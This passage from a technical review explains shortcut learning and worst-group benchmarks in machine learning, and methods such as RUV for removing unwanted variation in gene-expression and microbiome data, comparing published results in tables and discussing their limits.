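Lin and colleagues also varied the strength of the spurious feature. The core feature matched the label in 80% or 90% of examples throughout a period of time. The spurious feature matched it in 99.9% of examples in the first half of the period and in 70%, 80% or 90% in the second. They then tested each model on four datasets in which the spurious feature's reliability ranged from 99.9% down to 10%. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across the four. ZIN also received each example's time as its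 auxiliary variable.

| Core feature matches | Spurious feature matches, on average | Standard training | EIIL | ZIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% |

EIIL's benefit depends on how much more predictive the spurious feature is than the core one in training. When the spurious feature led by 15 points, EIIL raised the lowest accuracy by 52 points. When the two were equally reliable, it raised it by only 5. In one setting where the core feature was the better predictor, EIIL lowered it by 41. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reference model sometimes learns both features, so its weaknesses no longer point to the spurious one alone. Applying EIIL to a model that depends only mildly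 on a confounder could therefore make it much worse.

ZIN did best in every row, but it was given information that the others lacked. Its accuracy fell as the two halves of the period became more alike, from 85.4% to 75.9% when the core feature was 90% reliable. The accuracy of a method given the true environments fell in almost the same way.

### Which feature a network picks up

In these tests, the features differed mainly in how well they predicted the label. But a network may also favor a feature because it is easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied this ease of extraction, which they call availability, separately from predictivity, which is how often a feature indicates the correct label.

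The researchers built each artificial example from two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature. They spread each number over 100 inputs and multiplied the spurious one by a chosen factor to make it more available. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time. The best possible classifier would also use the spurious feature to some extent, so they measured how much more a trained network relied on it than that classifier did.

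When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the spurious feature was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. This bias toward the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks and slight in purely linear models. Passing the core feature through extra nonlinear transformations, which made it harder to decode, also increased reliance on the spurious feature.

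Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for an idealized network with two layers. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the amplification and μ is the distance from the class average to the boundary between the classes, in standard deviations of the feature. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The weaker feature therefore wins if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would need about five times the amplification.

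In images, size has a similar effect to amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features, and trained a standard image network to predict the label. When the spurious shape was four times as large as the core one, the network relied more on the spurious shape, even when it was less predictive. This may explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. In experiments based on Waterbirds, enlarging the bird or removing the background's color helped networks classify birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately.

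These results give the two-stage methods partial support, since a first model is likely to rely on a large, simple background. But a feature's availability depends on how the image looks, regardless of which feature the researcher wants the model to use. If the bird fills the frame and the misleading cue is a small mark in one corner, the first model will probably learn the bird, and researchers will learn little about the mark from the model's errors.

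### A perfect feature that training passes over

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case in which a network keeps relying on an easier feature even though the core feature is always right. Each example has 300 inputs. One is the core feature, which equals the label, +1 or −1. Another is a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is multiplied by 10. The other 298 are random noise.

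A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples classified all of them correctly and reduced its training loss to about one-billionth. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label 10% of the time, and the model's accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 epochs. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the spurious feature agreed with the label and on about 30% of the others.

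This happens because, among the solutions that fit the training data, gradient descent on a linear model moves toward the one with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The margin is the model's output multiplied by the true label. The spurious input is ten times as large as the core input, so a weight of 0.1 on it provides as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core input. The spurious feature is wrong for about 100 training examples, but the model can fit these individually through the noise. New examples have different noise, so this memorization doesn't help with them.

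Puli and colleagues proved that the model depends more on the spurious feature than on the core one if the exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions, and the spurious feature is large enough. The result holds even if the model has fewer weights than there are training examples.

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models show little preference for the available feature. Their finding need not conflict with the result above, because their inputs contained only the two features, with no separate noise that a linear model could use to memorize the exceptions. Puli and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of perfect core features also left out the noise, and concluded that standard training learns only the core feature.

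The remedy changes the loss to penalize very large margins, without trying to find the exceptions. This encourages the model to give all examples the same margin. One version adds a penalty proportional to the square of the model's output. For the linear task with more examples than inputs, the researchers proved that only the core feature can produce equal margins on every training example. One of the modified losses gave the linear model near-perfect test accuracy, and a neural network that had scored below chance reached 100%.

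The argument requires a core feature that always matches the label. In the colored digits, shape matches the label in only 75% of the training images, so a model that uses shape alone cannot give every image the same positive margin. The remedy works without a guess about what the first model has learned, but it requires labels that contain no errors.

### Noise, batch size and more than one shortcut

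In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) tracked color and shape through training on a two-class version of Colored MNIST. The network learned color quickly, and shape became dominant only later. Two-stage methods rely on this order when they stop the first model early. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on color, although the noise carried no information about the label. That fits the linear task, where noise let the model memorize exceptions without learning the core feature.

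By contrast, training on smaller batches of images reduced the reliance on color. Li and colleagues explain this with a theory in which updates based on the whole training set favor the spurious feature and updates based on small batches favor the core one. They assume that separate parts of the network handle the two features. If this pattern holds more widely, small batches would produce a better model in the first stage, but its errors would be less informative for the second.

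The analysis by Li and colleagues covers one core feature and one spurious feature, as do the colored digits and the other artificial classification tasks above, but the genomic simulations included up to ten hidden factors. An image collection could also contain several misleading cues. Suppose most photographs of waterbirds show a lake and carry a particular photographer's watermark. If the first model relies on the lake, it will misclassify waterbirds on land, most of which still have the watermark. Giving those images more weight would weaken the link between waterbirds and lakes but leave the link with the watermark intact.

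## Gene-expression studies with a known answer

Nobody knows a drug's true effect on every gene, so researchers can't grade a correction on real data the way they do on simulated data. They can instead choose a study where they already know something about the samples, such as each donor's sex or each tumor's type. They hide that fact from the correction method and see whether the corrected measurements reveal it. They can also look for genes that ought to respond, or compare the results with those from a second measuring technology. These checks cover only part of the answer, but the batches, control genes and replicates are real, so they can violate the method's assumptions in ways that nobody planned.

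### Recovering sex, tumor type and drug

Jacob and colleagues tried several corrections on three datasets from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes. After each correction, they ran a standard clustering algorithm on the samples and compared the clusters with the known groups. Their error score is 0 for a perfect match and one less than the number of groups when the clusters are unrelated to the groups. For two groups of equal size, a score of 0.75 means each cluster is three-quarters one group and one-quarter the other.

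The first collection came from the brains of five men and five women. The original researchers took tissue from three brain regions of each person and sent part of every sample to each of three laboratories, which produced 84 usable measurements, each covering 12,600 genes. The goal was to recover the grouping by sex, using 799 housekeeping genes as controls.

The second contained 147 brain tumors of three subtypes, which laboratories had measured on three microarray platforms. Jacob and colleagues tested the corrections on all these measurements, then built a confounded version in which each subtype's measurements came from a different platform. In both versions, they kept five tumors' measurements from all three platforms as replicates.

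The third collection came from rats given one of eight drugs. Its 186 measurements differed in tissue (liver or blood), platform and time since the dose.

| Correction | Sex (0 to 1) | Tumor subtype, all data (0 to 2) | Tumor subtype, confounded (0 to 2) | Drug (0 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Subtracting the average of each recorded batch | above 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.93 | 5.1 |
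| Control genes (naive RUV-2) | 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Control genes, with a penalty on large loadings | 0.67 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Replicates | 0.77 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| Control genes and replicates, with the penalty | 0.45 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

The two zeros in the confounded column reflect platform differences rather than successful correction. Without correction, the tumors formed three clusters because they came from three platforms, and in this version each platform held one subtype. Naive RUV-2 gave the same result because it removed only two components and left much of the platform effect in place. When it removed a third, its error on the full data fell to 0.15, but it could no longer recover the subtypes in the confounded version, and no setting worked for both.

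The replicate correction was the only one in the table that did reasonably well on both versions. Jacob and colleagues improved it by alternating between estimating the wanted groups and estimating the unwanted variation, which reduced the errors to 0.17 and 0.16. Subtracting each platform's average failed under confounding, even though the platforms were recorded, because it also removed most of the difference between subtypes.

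To test how much the choice of control genes mattered, Jacob and colleagues repeated the corrections with every gene as a control. In the brain data, the error of the penalized correction rose from 0.67 to 0.99, so using only housekeeping genes had helped. In the tumor data most results changed only a little, and in the rat data they didn't change at all. Housekeeping genes were apparently no less affected by a tumor's subtype or a toxic drug than other genes were. This is plausible, since sex affects few genes, whereas cancer and poisoning affect many. The replicate correction barely depended on the choice, and its error in the brain data was 0.77 with either set of controls.

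Testing the control genes one at a time would not have identified the housekeeping genes as good controls. In the brain data, a typical housekeeping gene was more closely associated with sex than a typical non-housekeeping gene. The housekeeping genes still worked because the largest patterns they shared had little to do with sex, and the correction uses only those shared patterns.

The replicate correction failed to remove differences between conditions that shared no replicates. The brain study used two versions of the microarray, and no sample had replicates on both, so Jacob and colleagues first centered the data separately for each version. When they skipped that step, the replicate correction failed completely, with an error of 1, while the correction using control genes removed the difference almost as well as before. The rat study had no replicates across time points, and the replicate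 correction left the effect of time in the data.

Jacob and colleagues conclude that replicates are the safer option when both kinds of control are available. At worst, a correction from replicates leaves some unwanted variation behind. Control genes can remove more of that variation, but they may also remove the signal if they respond to it. In the published article, they add a simulation in which the wanted and unwanted factors were either independent or identical. The error of naive RUV-2 rose from 0.17 with independent factors to 0.67 with identical ones, even with perfect control genes. The error of the replicate correction was about 0.3 in both cases.

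### The same brains, cleaned in two ways

In the benchmark on sex, differences between brain regions counted as unwanted variation, but a researcher who studies brain regions would want to keep them. Jiang and colleagues used the same 84 measurements to show how an analyst decides which variation is unwanted, whether deliberately or not, by naming controls and replicates for RUV-III.

Before correction, the measurements clustered by laboratory. In their first analysis, Jiang and colleagues used 33 spike-ins as controls and treated the parts of one tissue sample as replicates. Those parts differed only in which laboratory had measured them, so RUV-III removed the laboratory effect. The measurements then clustered by brain region, with the cerebellum in one cluster and the two areas of cortex in the other.

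Their second analysis used the 799 housekeeping genes as controls, some of which differ in activity between brain regions. It treated all measurements from one person as replicates, regardless of region. RUV-III therefore removed differences between regions along with the laboratory effect, and the measurements clustered by person. Differences between the sexes remained, because sex doesn't vary among measurements from one person.

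The second analysis was better for studying sex. Fewer than 4% of the genes on the microarray are on the X or Y chromosome, so a random list of 50 genes would contain about two such genes. Among the 50 genes most strongly associated with sex, 15 were on these chromosomes before correction and 24 after the second analysis. Even when Jiang and colleagues looked only at genes on the X and Y chromosomes, the largest source of variation was the laboratory before correction and the brain region after the first analysis. Men and women separated clearly only after the second analysis.

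Someone comparing cortex with cerebellum would need the first analysis, because the second removes the difference they want to study. Jiang and colleagues stress that neither choice is better in general. The strength of a correction can also determine which differences remain. With the penalized method, Jacob and colleagues found that samples clustered by brain region under a large penalty and by sex under a smaller one.

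### Fear conditioning in mice

Sex has a strong, permanent effect on the expression of a few genes, but many experiments look for weaker and briefer effects. In *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies*, Peixoto, Risso and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed published sequencing data from the mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In most of the studies, samples did not group by treatment after standard normalization, which only adjusts for how many reads each sample received. The exceptions involved large effects, such as a big age difference or severe neurodegeneration.

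They then ran their own experiment on fear conditioning, in which a mouse learns to fear a chamber where it received a mild electric shock. They compared five mice 30 minutes after the shock with five that had been handled but not trained, and also included five that had returned to the chamber a day later. As control genes, they used 625 that had shown no sign of a response in an earlier microarray study of the same treatments (a p-value above 0.8 in every comparison). They used RUVs with five hidden factors and treated mice from the same group as replicates.

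Peixoto and colleagues found 34 genes that responded to fear conditioning when they used standard normalization, and 403 when they used RUVs. A longer list could contain more mistakes, so they also checked genes whose response other experiments had confirmed. The standard analysis detected 60% of these positive controls and RUVs detected 94%. RUVs also roughly doubled agreement with the microarray study on the top-ranked genes.

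Of these results, the positive controls are the best evidence that RUVs recovered real effects, although they tended to be genes with large responses, which are the easiest to find. The agreement with microarrays is not fully independent evidence, because the 625 control genes came from the same microarray study. The clear separation of the treatment groups after correction is weaker evidence, because RUVs treated differences between mice in the same group as unwanted. Removing those differences tends to make each group cluster more tightly, whether or not the treatment had an effect.

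Peixoto and colleagues also combined their data with data from another laboratory, whose mice had learned the location of objects. After standard normalization, about 7,000 genes, including most housekeeping genes, appeared to differ in expression between the two kinds of learning. Most of these differences probably came from the difference between laboratories. When the researchers applied RUVs, using the untrained mice from both laboratories as replicates, no genes appeared to differ between the two kinds of learning, and 308 responded to both. When the two datasets were analyzed separately, only 46 genes responded in both.

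Peixoto and colleagues suggest from this that both kinds of learning change the same genes. The zero is weaker evidence than the 308 because each laboratory taught only one of the tasks. If a real difference between the tasks followed the same pattern across genes as the difference between laboratories, RUVs would have removed both.

### Tumors on two technologies

Measuring the same tumors with a second technology provides a check that doesn't depend on a list of known genes. TCGA, the public cancer collection, has both sequencing and microarray data for many tumors. The two methods have different technical faults, so a relationship between genes that appears in both is more likely to be real. Molania and colleagues used this check to test RUV-III with pseudo-replicates, which are averages of similar tumors that substitute for repeated measurements.

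In the rectal cancer data, samples processed in 2010 had very different library sizes (total numbers of reads) from later ones. Standard normalization divides every count in a sample by one number. This works for genes whose counts rise in proportion to library size, but some genes' counts don't. If a gene's count stays at 100 when the library doubles, dividing by the library size makes the gene seem half as active. The normalized counts of such genes then rise and fall together for no biological reason.

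After standard normalization, for example, the genes *TMF1* and *BCLAF1* had a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the version. The correlation was absent from the microarray data, and it disappeared after RUV-III. Standard normalization also hid a correlation between *MDH2* and *EIF4H*, which was −0.05 after standard normalization and 0.7 after RUV-III, in line with the microarrays. Molania and colleagues report that, across the gene pairs they examined, correlations agreed much better with the microarrays after RUV-III than after standard normalization.

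Known tumor subtypes also separated more clearly after RUV-III, but this is weaker evidence because Molania and colleagues had used the same subtypes to construct the pseudo-replicates. To test how much the method relied on the subtype labels, they shuffled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of them before building the pseudo-replicates. In rectal cancer, RUV-III still removed library-size effects and preserved the subtypes better than standard normalization at every level of shuffling. In breast cancer, it separated the subtypes slightly worse than standard normalization once 60% or more of the labels were shuffled. Finer results were less robust. In rectal cancer, the activity of one gene, *FBXL14*, predicted survival after the original correction, but when labels were shuffled, it did so only at the 20% level.

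The breast cancer data also raised doubts about one of the known answers. Researchers usually divide these tumors into five subtypes, one of which, "normal-like", resembles healthy tissue. Molania and colleagues found no normal-like tumors in another dataset, for which a laser had cut the cancer cells out of the surrounding tissue, so the subtype probably reflects samples with few cancer cells. A benchmark that rewards a correction for preserving all five subtypes would therefore reward it for keeping some unwanted variation.

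### Lupus and the interferon genes

Newer machines measure gene activity in single cells. To compare patients with healthy people, analysts often add up the counts from all of a person's cells of one type, which is called pseudobulking. *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data* (December 2025) tested RUV methods on pseudobulk data from a study of lupus, an autoimmune disease. The laboratory had processed the samples in four rounds. Of the 85 samples in the comparison, those from two of the rounds all came from healthy people.

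The researchers first added artificial effects to 10% of the genes of 37 healthy people. RUV-4 produced too many false discoveries, even when the mock treatment was balanced across processing rounds. RUV-2 and RUV-III kept false discoveries near the intended rate when processing round and mock treatment were confounded, and they worked best when the researchers estimated the hidden factors separately for each cell type. However, the researchers kept the artificial effects out of the control genes, so this test did not include bad controls.

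They then compared lupus patients with healthy people. For a partial answer key, they used 100 genes that respond to interferon, an immune signal that earlier studies had linked to lupus. Without any correction for processing round, the analysis flagged 1,727 genes in one type of T cell. Of these, 1,012 also differed between processing rounds among healthy people, so many of them were probably false discoveries. Yet this uncorrected analysis found more of the interferon genes than any other:

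| Analysis | Interferon genes detected in at least one cell type (of 100) |
|---|---|
| No correction for processing round | 92 |
| Regression on the recorded round | 82 |
| RUV-III, first set of control genes | 88 |
| RUV-III, second set of control genes | 86 |
| RUV-III with pseudosamples | 82 |

The two sets of control genes came from different published methods for finding genes with stable activity. Both sets led to nearly the same number of interferon genes, but the overall discoveries were quite different. In the T cells, RUV-III flagged 127 genes only with the first set and 112 only with the second. The researchers concluded that at least one set was wrong for these blood cells, but they could not tell which from the interferon genes.

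Replicates were also missing from the fourth processing round among the healthy people in the first test, and several of that round's samples still clustered together after RUV-III. The researchers therefore created pseudosamples by randomly drawing cells of the same type from people in the same processing round who shared a disease status and ancestry. RUV-III then treated pseudosamples that differed only in processing round as replicates, and used every gene as a control. On average, this version flagged fewer genes than regression on the recorded round but found about as many interferon genes. In most cell types, the genes it flagged also matched the biological processes associated with interferon more closely. It needs a record of at least one source of unwanted variation, so it can't make up for a lost batch record.

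### Spike-ins that differ between treatments

Spike-ins have failed as controls even though they can't respond to a drug or a disease. Researchers tested the common set of 92 in two sequencing experiments, one on commercial reference samples of human RNA and the other on treated and untreated zebrafish. The share of reads from spike-ins varied widely between separate preparations of the same reference sample, although it should have been constant.

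The share also depended on the biology. It was consistently higher in one reference sample than in the other, and higher in treated fish than in untreated ones. One possible reason is that the number of reads is limited, so when a sample contributes less RNA of its own, the same amount of spike-in takes up a larger share. The spike-in's read count may therefore appear to respond to the biology, even though nothing in the body can affect the spike-in itself.

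The same technical problem also affected spike-ins and ordinary genes differently. Most genes should have shown no difference between two untreated fish samples, but the spike-ins had shifted relative to the genes. A correction that assumed the same shift for both would have made genes throughout the genome look more active in one sample.

RUVg, the version of RUV-2 for counts, gave reasonable results with the same spike-ins because it doesn't assume equal shifts. It still worked better with a larger set of control genes from the data, since only 59 spike-ins were usable.

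### A correction that erased the difference between two pigs

The clearest case of overcorrection comes from data on gut bacteria, which analysts correct with the same methods as gene-expression data. Fachrul, Méric and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing and removing the effect of unwanted technical variations in microbiome data*, took feces from two pigs and deliberately varied how they stored the samples, extracted the DNA and prepared it for sequencing. A good correction should make samples from the same pig look alike while keeping the two pigs' samples distinguishable.

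Before correction, the pigs were easy to tell apart, and storage conditions and preparation kits caused smaller differences. Fachrul and colleagues used a silhouette score to measure how well the pigs separated. The score is near 1 for compact, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was −0.009 after RUVg, which had removed the difference between the pigs, and 0.75 after a version of RUV-III for counts.

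Yet RUVg scored best on a common measure of how evenly the samples match each other, at 8.64, compared with 6.95 for RUV-III and 3.98 for data with only a standard transformation. Going by this measure, an analyst who didn't know that the samples came from two animals would have chosen RUVg, which erased the difference between them.

RUVg was the only correction in the comparison that didn't use a record of which pig each sample came from. The other methods had an advantage on this test because they could treat samples from one pig as replicates and make their measurements more similar. That advantage doesn't explain why RUVg destroyed a separation that was already visible. The controls may have been part of the problem. Sequencing measures each microbe's share of the total, so if one pig has much more of one species, the shares of all the others fall, including the controls'.

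### False confidence from a cleaned table

A correction can also leave the estimated effects unbiased but make them look more certain than they are. This happens when one person cleans the data and another analyzes the cleaned table as if nobody had adjusted it.

In the earlier example of a laboratory with 100 samples, batch B holds 80% of the treated samples and 20% of the untreated ones. If the batches were recorded, a technician can fit a regression on treatment and batch, subtract the estimated batch effect from every reading, and pass on the result. A colleague who then compares the 50 treated samples with the 50 untreated ones will get the same estimated drug effect as the technician's regression. But the colleague's software will calculate the standard error as if the treated and untreated samples were spread evenly across the batches, when confounding has reduced the information in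 the 100 samples to that of 64 evenly spread ones.

The standard error is therefore only 80% of what it should be, and a test that should flag 5% of the genes that don't respond flags about 12%. If batch B held 90% of the treated samples and 10% of the untreated ones, the data would be only as informative as 36 evenly spread samples, and the test would flag about 24%. The extra false positives disappear if treatment and batch are unrelated, which is another reason to balance the design.

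The remedy is to keep the batch, or the estimated hidden factors, as explanatory variables in the final regression. Cleaning may also remove some of the biology, so the pseudobulk study advises against testing for differences on a cleaned table. In the brain example, Jiang and colleagues did calculate p-values from the cleaned table, but they note that their theory doesn't address whether such p-values are valid.

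### Diagnostics when nobody knows the answer

Most analysts have no second pig or known subtype to recover. They rely on a few standard plots and lists, each of which detects some problems and misses others.

A relative log expression (RLE) plot compares whole samples. The analyst takes the logarithm of every measurement, subtracts each gene's median across all samples, and draws a box for each sample showing the spread of its values. If most genes have similar activity in all samples, every box should be centered on zero and have about the same height. In the fear-conditioning study, standard normalization centered the boxes, but those for two of the 15 mice were still much taller than the rest. RUVs corrected this difference.

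An RLE plot can miss a strong batch effect. Suppose half the samples belong to batch B, which raises half of the genes by 1 unit and lowers the other half by 1 unit. Each gene's median lies midway between the batches, so every sample has half its genes about 0.5 above their medians and half about 0.5 below, and all the boxes look alike. The plot also can't distinguish wanted from unwanted variation, so a correction that made every sample identical would produce a perfect plot. RUVg could score so well on Fachrul and colleagues' measure of evenness because that measure came from this plot.

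Analysts also plot the samples by their first two principal components and look for clusters, but this reveals only the largest patterns. In the TCGA colon cancer data, Molania and colleagues found that tests on individual genes still detected the effects of library size after standard normalization, while such a plot showed no sign of them. They therefore recommend checking individual genes.

In the brain data, the histogram of p-values sloped upward to the right before correction. It moved closer to the ideal shape, flat with a peak near zero, after the first RUV-III analysis, and closer still after the second. This is encouraging but inconclusive, since false effects and overcorrection can both be present even when the histogram has that shape.

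Positive controls, such as the interferon genes in lupus, show whether an analysis still detects effects that should be there. They can reveal overcorrection, but they don't measure how many discoveries are false. In the lupus data, the uncorrected analysis scored highest on these controls. Most genes known to respond also have large effects, so they may still be detected after a correction that removes weaker effects.

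Different scores can also rank the same methods differently. In the brain benchmark, the replicate correction separated the sexes less well than other methods when the clustering used many genes. But it did as well or better at finding sex-chromosome genes whose expression differed between men and women.

Peixoto and colleagues recommend adding hidden factors one at a time until the plots look right, then checking the p-values and controls and going back if the results are unsatisfactory. This is practical, but an analyst who stops at the number of factors that makes the samples separate by treatment can no longer use that separation as independent evidence that the correction worked. Jacob and colleagues avoided this problem in the brain benchmark by choosing the strength of the penalized correction from RLE plots and reserving the donors' sex for the final score.

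## Image and text benchmarks with the group labels held back

Machine-learning researchers can also test a correction on a dataset with labels for the spurious attribute. They withhold those labels during training and use them afterward to compute worst-group accuracy. Papers on debiasing without such labels usually report this score for Waterbirds and three larger datasets.

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs. The model has to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. MultiNLI contains about 412,000 pairs of sentences. The model has to predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are the spurious feature. CivilComments contains about 448,000 online comments. The model has to classify each one as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is any mention of certain demographic groups, such as women or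 Muslims.

### Scores on the four benchmarks

The table below lists Fazla and Hashemi's method as TCSL-CS and includes two methods not mentioned above. Evidential Alignment uses a model's uncertainty to detect its bias. SCER, which Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, trains with group labels and penalizes a classifier for using the directions in which groups of the same class differ. The results for SCER and group DRO give an idea of how much group labels can help.

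| Method | Group labels used for | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Settings | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% | JTT's developers |
| JTT (2021) | Settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | Its developers |
| ShortcutProbe (2025) | Nothing | 90.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% | 79.9% | CHORD's developers |
| Evidential Alignment | Nothing | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 80.2% | CHORD's developers |
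| NSF (2025) | Nothing | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% | Its developers |
| TCSL-CS (2026) | Nothing | 91.9% | – | – | – | Its developers |
| CHORD (2026) | Nothing | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% | Its developers |
| Group DRO | Training and settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | JTT's developers |
| SCER (2025) | Training and settings | 91.2% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 74.0% | Its developers |

Li and colleagues used the better of the published score and their own rerun for each competing method. Their method, CHORD, scores highest on all four datasets among methods that don't use group labels. It also matches or exceeds group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI.

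Group DRO is a weak reference on CivilComments. The benchmark reports the lowest accuracy across 16 overlapping groups, which are the toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities, and group DRO cannot train on overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on four coarser groups, based on whether a comment mentions any identity at all. They add that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well. The four methods that score close to 80% on this dataset may also share a setup choice that the older methods lacked, since four separate advances would be unlikely to score within one point of each other.

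CHORD improves worst-group scores but lowers average accuracy. On CelebA, its average is 90.8%, compared with 95.6% for standard training, so it makes about twice as many mistakes overall. On Waterbirds, the average falls by less than two points.

Small differences between rows mean little, because the same method can score very differently when different researchers run it. Standard training on CelebA has a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% in the table, but Park and colleagues list it at 62.6%, a figure from an earlier comparison of many methods. That comparison also gives 78.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds, instead of 91.4%. This 13-point gap is twice as large as the one between JTT and CHORD. CHORD's scores appear to vary by only about half a point, but the runs behind that figure retrained only the last layer on top of one fixed network. On CelebA, CHORD averaged 88.6% across three separately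 trained networks, so its result there does not depend on one unusually good network.

### How much comes from balancing the classes

A rerun by another group, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), came within a point of JTT's published scores, using its developers' settings. It also included a much simpler method, which gives the classes equal weight and makes no attempt to find hidden groups:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
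|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| Equal weight for each class | 85.8% | 80.4% | 67.7% |
| JTT | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |

Balancing the classes achieved 95% of JTT's improvement on Waterbirds, 97% on CelebA and 86% on CivilComments. In both image datasets, the worst group belongs to the rarer class, which is waterbirds in Waterbirds and blond people in CelebA (15% of the training images). Giving that whole class more weight helps the worst group even if nobody knows the group exists.

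One newer method, from Fazla and Hashemi, scored almost 11 points higher on Waterbirds than standard training on balanced classes, which reached 81.2% in their experiments. Class-balanced training is the fairer baseline for judging how well a method finds hidden groups, because it uses only information available to every method.

### Choosing the settings

JTT does not use group labels in training, but its developers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images that had group labels.

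Someone without these labels could choose the version with the best average accuracy instead. Liu and colleagues tested this for JTT, for Learning from Failure (LfF), and for CVaR DRO, the related method that concentrates at each step on the examples with the highest current loss:

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
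|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All entries are worst-group accuracies. When settings were chosen by average accuracy, all three methods did worse than standard training, which scored 72.6% and 47.2% with settings that Liu and colleagues had chosen using group labels. Choosing by average accuracy typically led to weaker regularization and more epochs, both of which make it easier for a network to memorize the rare images.

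Group labels can improve standard training too. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which standard training reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA after researchers used validation group labels to choose its settings. The first figure equals JTT's, and the second is only about three points lower. Liu and colleagues also used group labels to tune standard training but got 72.6% and 47.2%, so the range of settings researchers try must matter a great deal.

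JTT does not need many labeled validation images. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.9% when Liu and colleagues used only 119 of them, a tenth of the full set, but dropped to 76.0% with half as many. If waterbirds are as common in the validation set as in training, 60 images include about seven waterbirds on land, so a single mistake changes the accuracy on that group by 14 points. On CelebA, JTT did slightly better with 993 validation photographs than with the full set.

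Collecting a few hundred labels may be feasible, but somebody has to know what to label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the practitioner must know about the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly, which excludes confounders that nobody suspects. They leave open whether any method can do well with the wrong groups or with none.

### Selection by inferred groups

Tsirigotis and colleagues responded with a method, uLA, that replaces group labels with a guess in both training and selection:

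1. Train a network on the images without any labels, for example by having it recognize altered copies of the same image. Freeze it, and fit a linear classifier on top to predict the class.
2. Use this classifier's predictions as a stand-in for the hidden attribute.
3. Train a second network, starting from the first. Before computing the loss, add to its outputs the logarithm of each class's share among images with the same stand-in prediction.
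4. Divide the validation images by true class and stand-in prediction. Choose the settings with the best accuracy in the worst of these inferred groups, or the best average across them.

Step 3 works like the addition in TCSL-CS. Step 4 addresses the selection problem, and the earlier example of 1,000 images shows why it can work. Suppose these are now validation images, and a stand-in based on the background misclassifies 40 of the 50 minority images and 20 of the 950 majority images. We must choose between two versions of the second network. Within each group, each version is as accurate on the images the stand-in gets right as on those it gets wrong.

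| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority images | 98% | 95% |
| Accuracy on minority images | 60% | 90% |
| Average accuracy | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy on the 60 images the stand-in misclassifies | 72.7% | 91.7% |

Version A has the higher average accuracy, and version B has the higher accuracy on the inferred group. But if the stand-in had learned to recognize birds, its 60 mistakes would include only about three minority images. Accuracy on those 60 images would then match the averages, 96.1% for version A and 94.8% for version B, and the analyst would choose version A. Choosing a version by its accuracy on inferred groups therefore depends on the same assumption as JTT's error set.

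uLA's worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. The first is about the same as JTT's score with labeled validation data, and the second is five points better, though it varied by almost four points between runs. For Waterbirds, the researchers replaced the first part of step 1 with a network that had already learned from a large general image collection. They also compared uLA with two other approaches that use no group labels. An earlier scheme for selection by inferred groups, which stops a standard network early and treats its predictions as the stand-in, scored 78.5% and 78.9%. MaskTune, which trains the model a second time with parts of the images masked, scored 86.4% and 78.0%.

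The choice of stand-in affects how well the selection works. Tsirigotis and colleagues trained many networks with different settings on small images where the type of distortion was the spurious feature, then compared each network's validation score with its true group-averaged accuracy. The correlation was 0.82 when the stand-in came from a network trained without labels and 0.69 when it came from ordinary supervised training, although the margins of error overlapped. A supervised network may fit its training images so closely that its mistakes no longer reveal the bias.

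### Which methods still need labels

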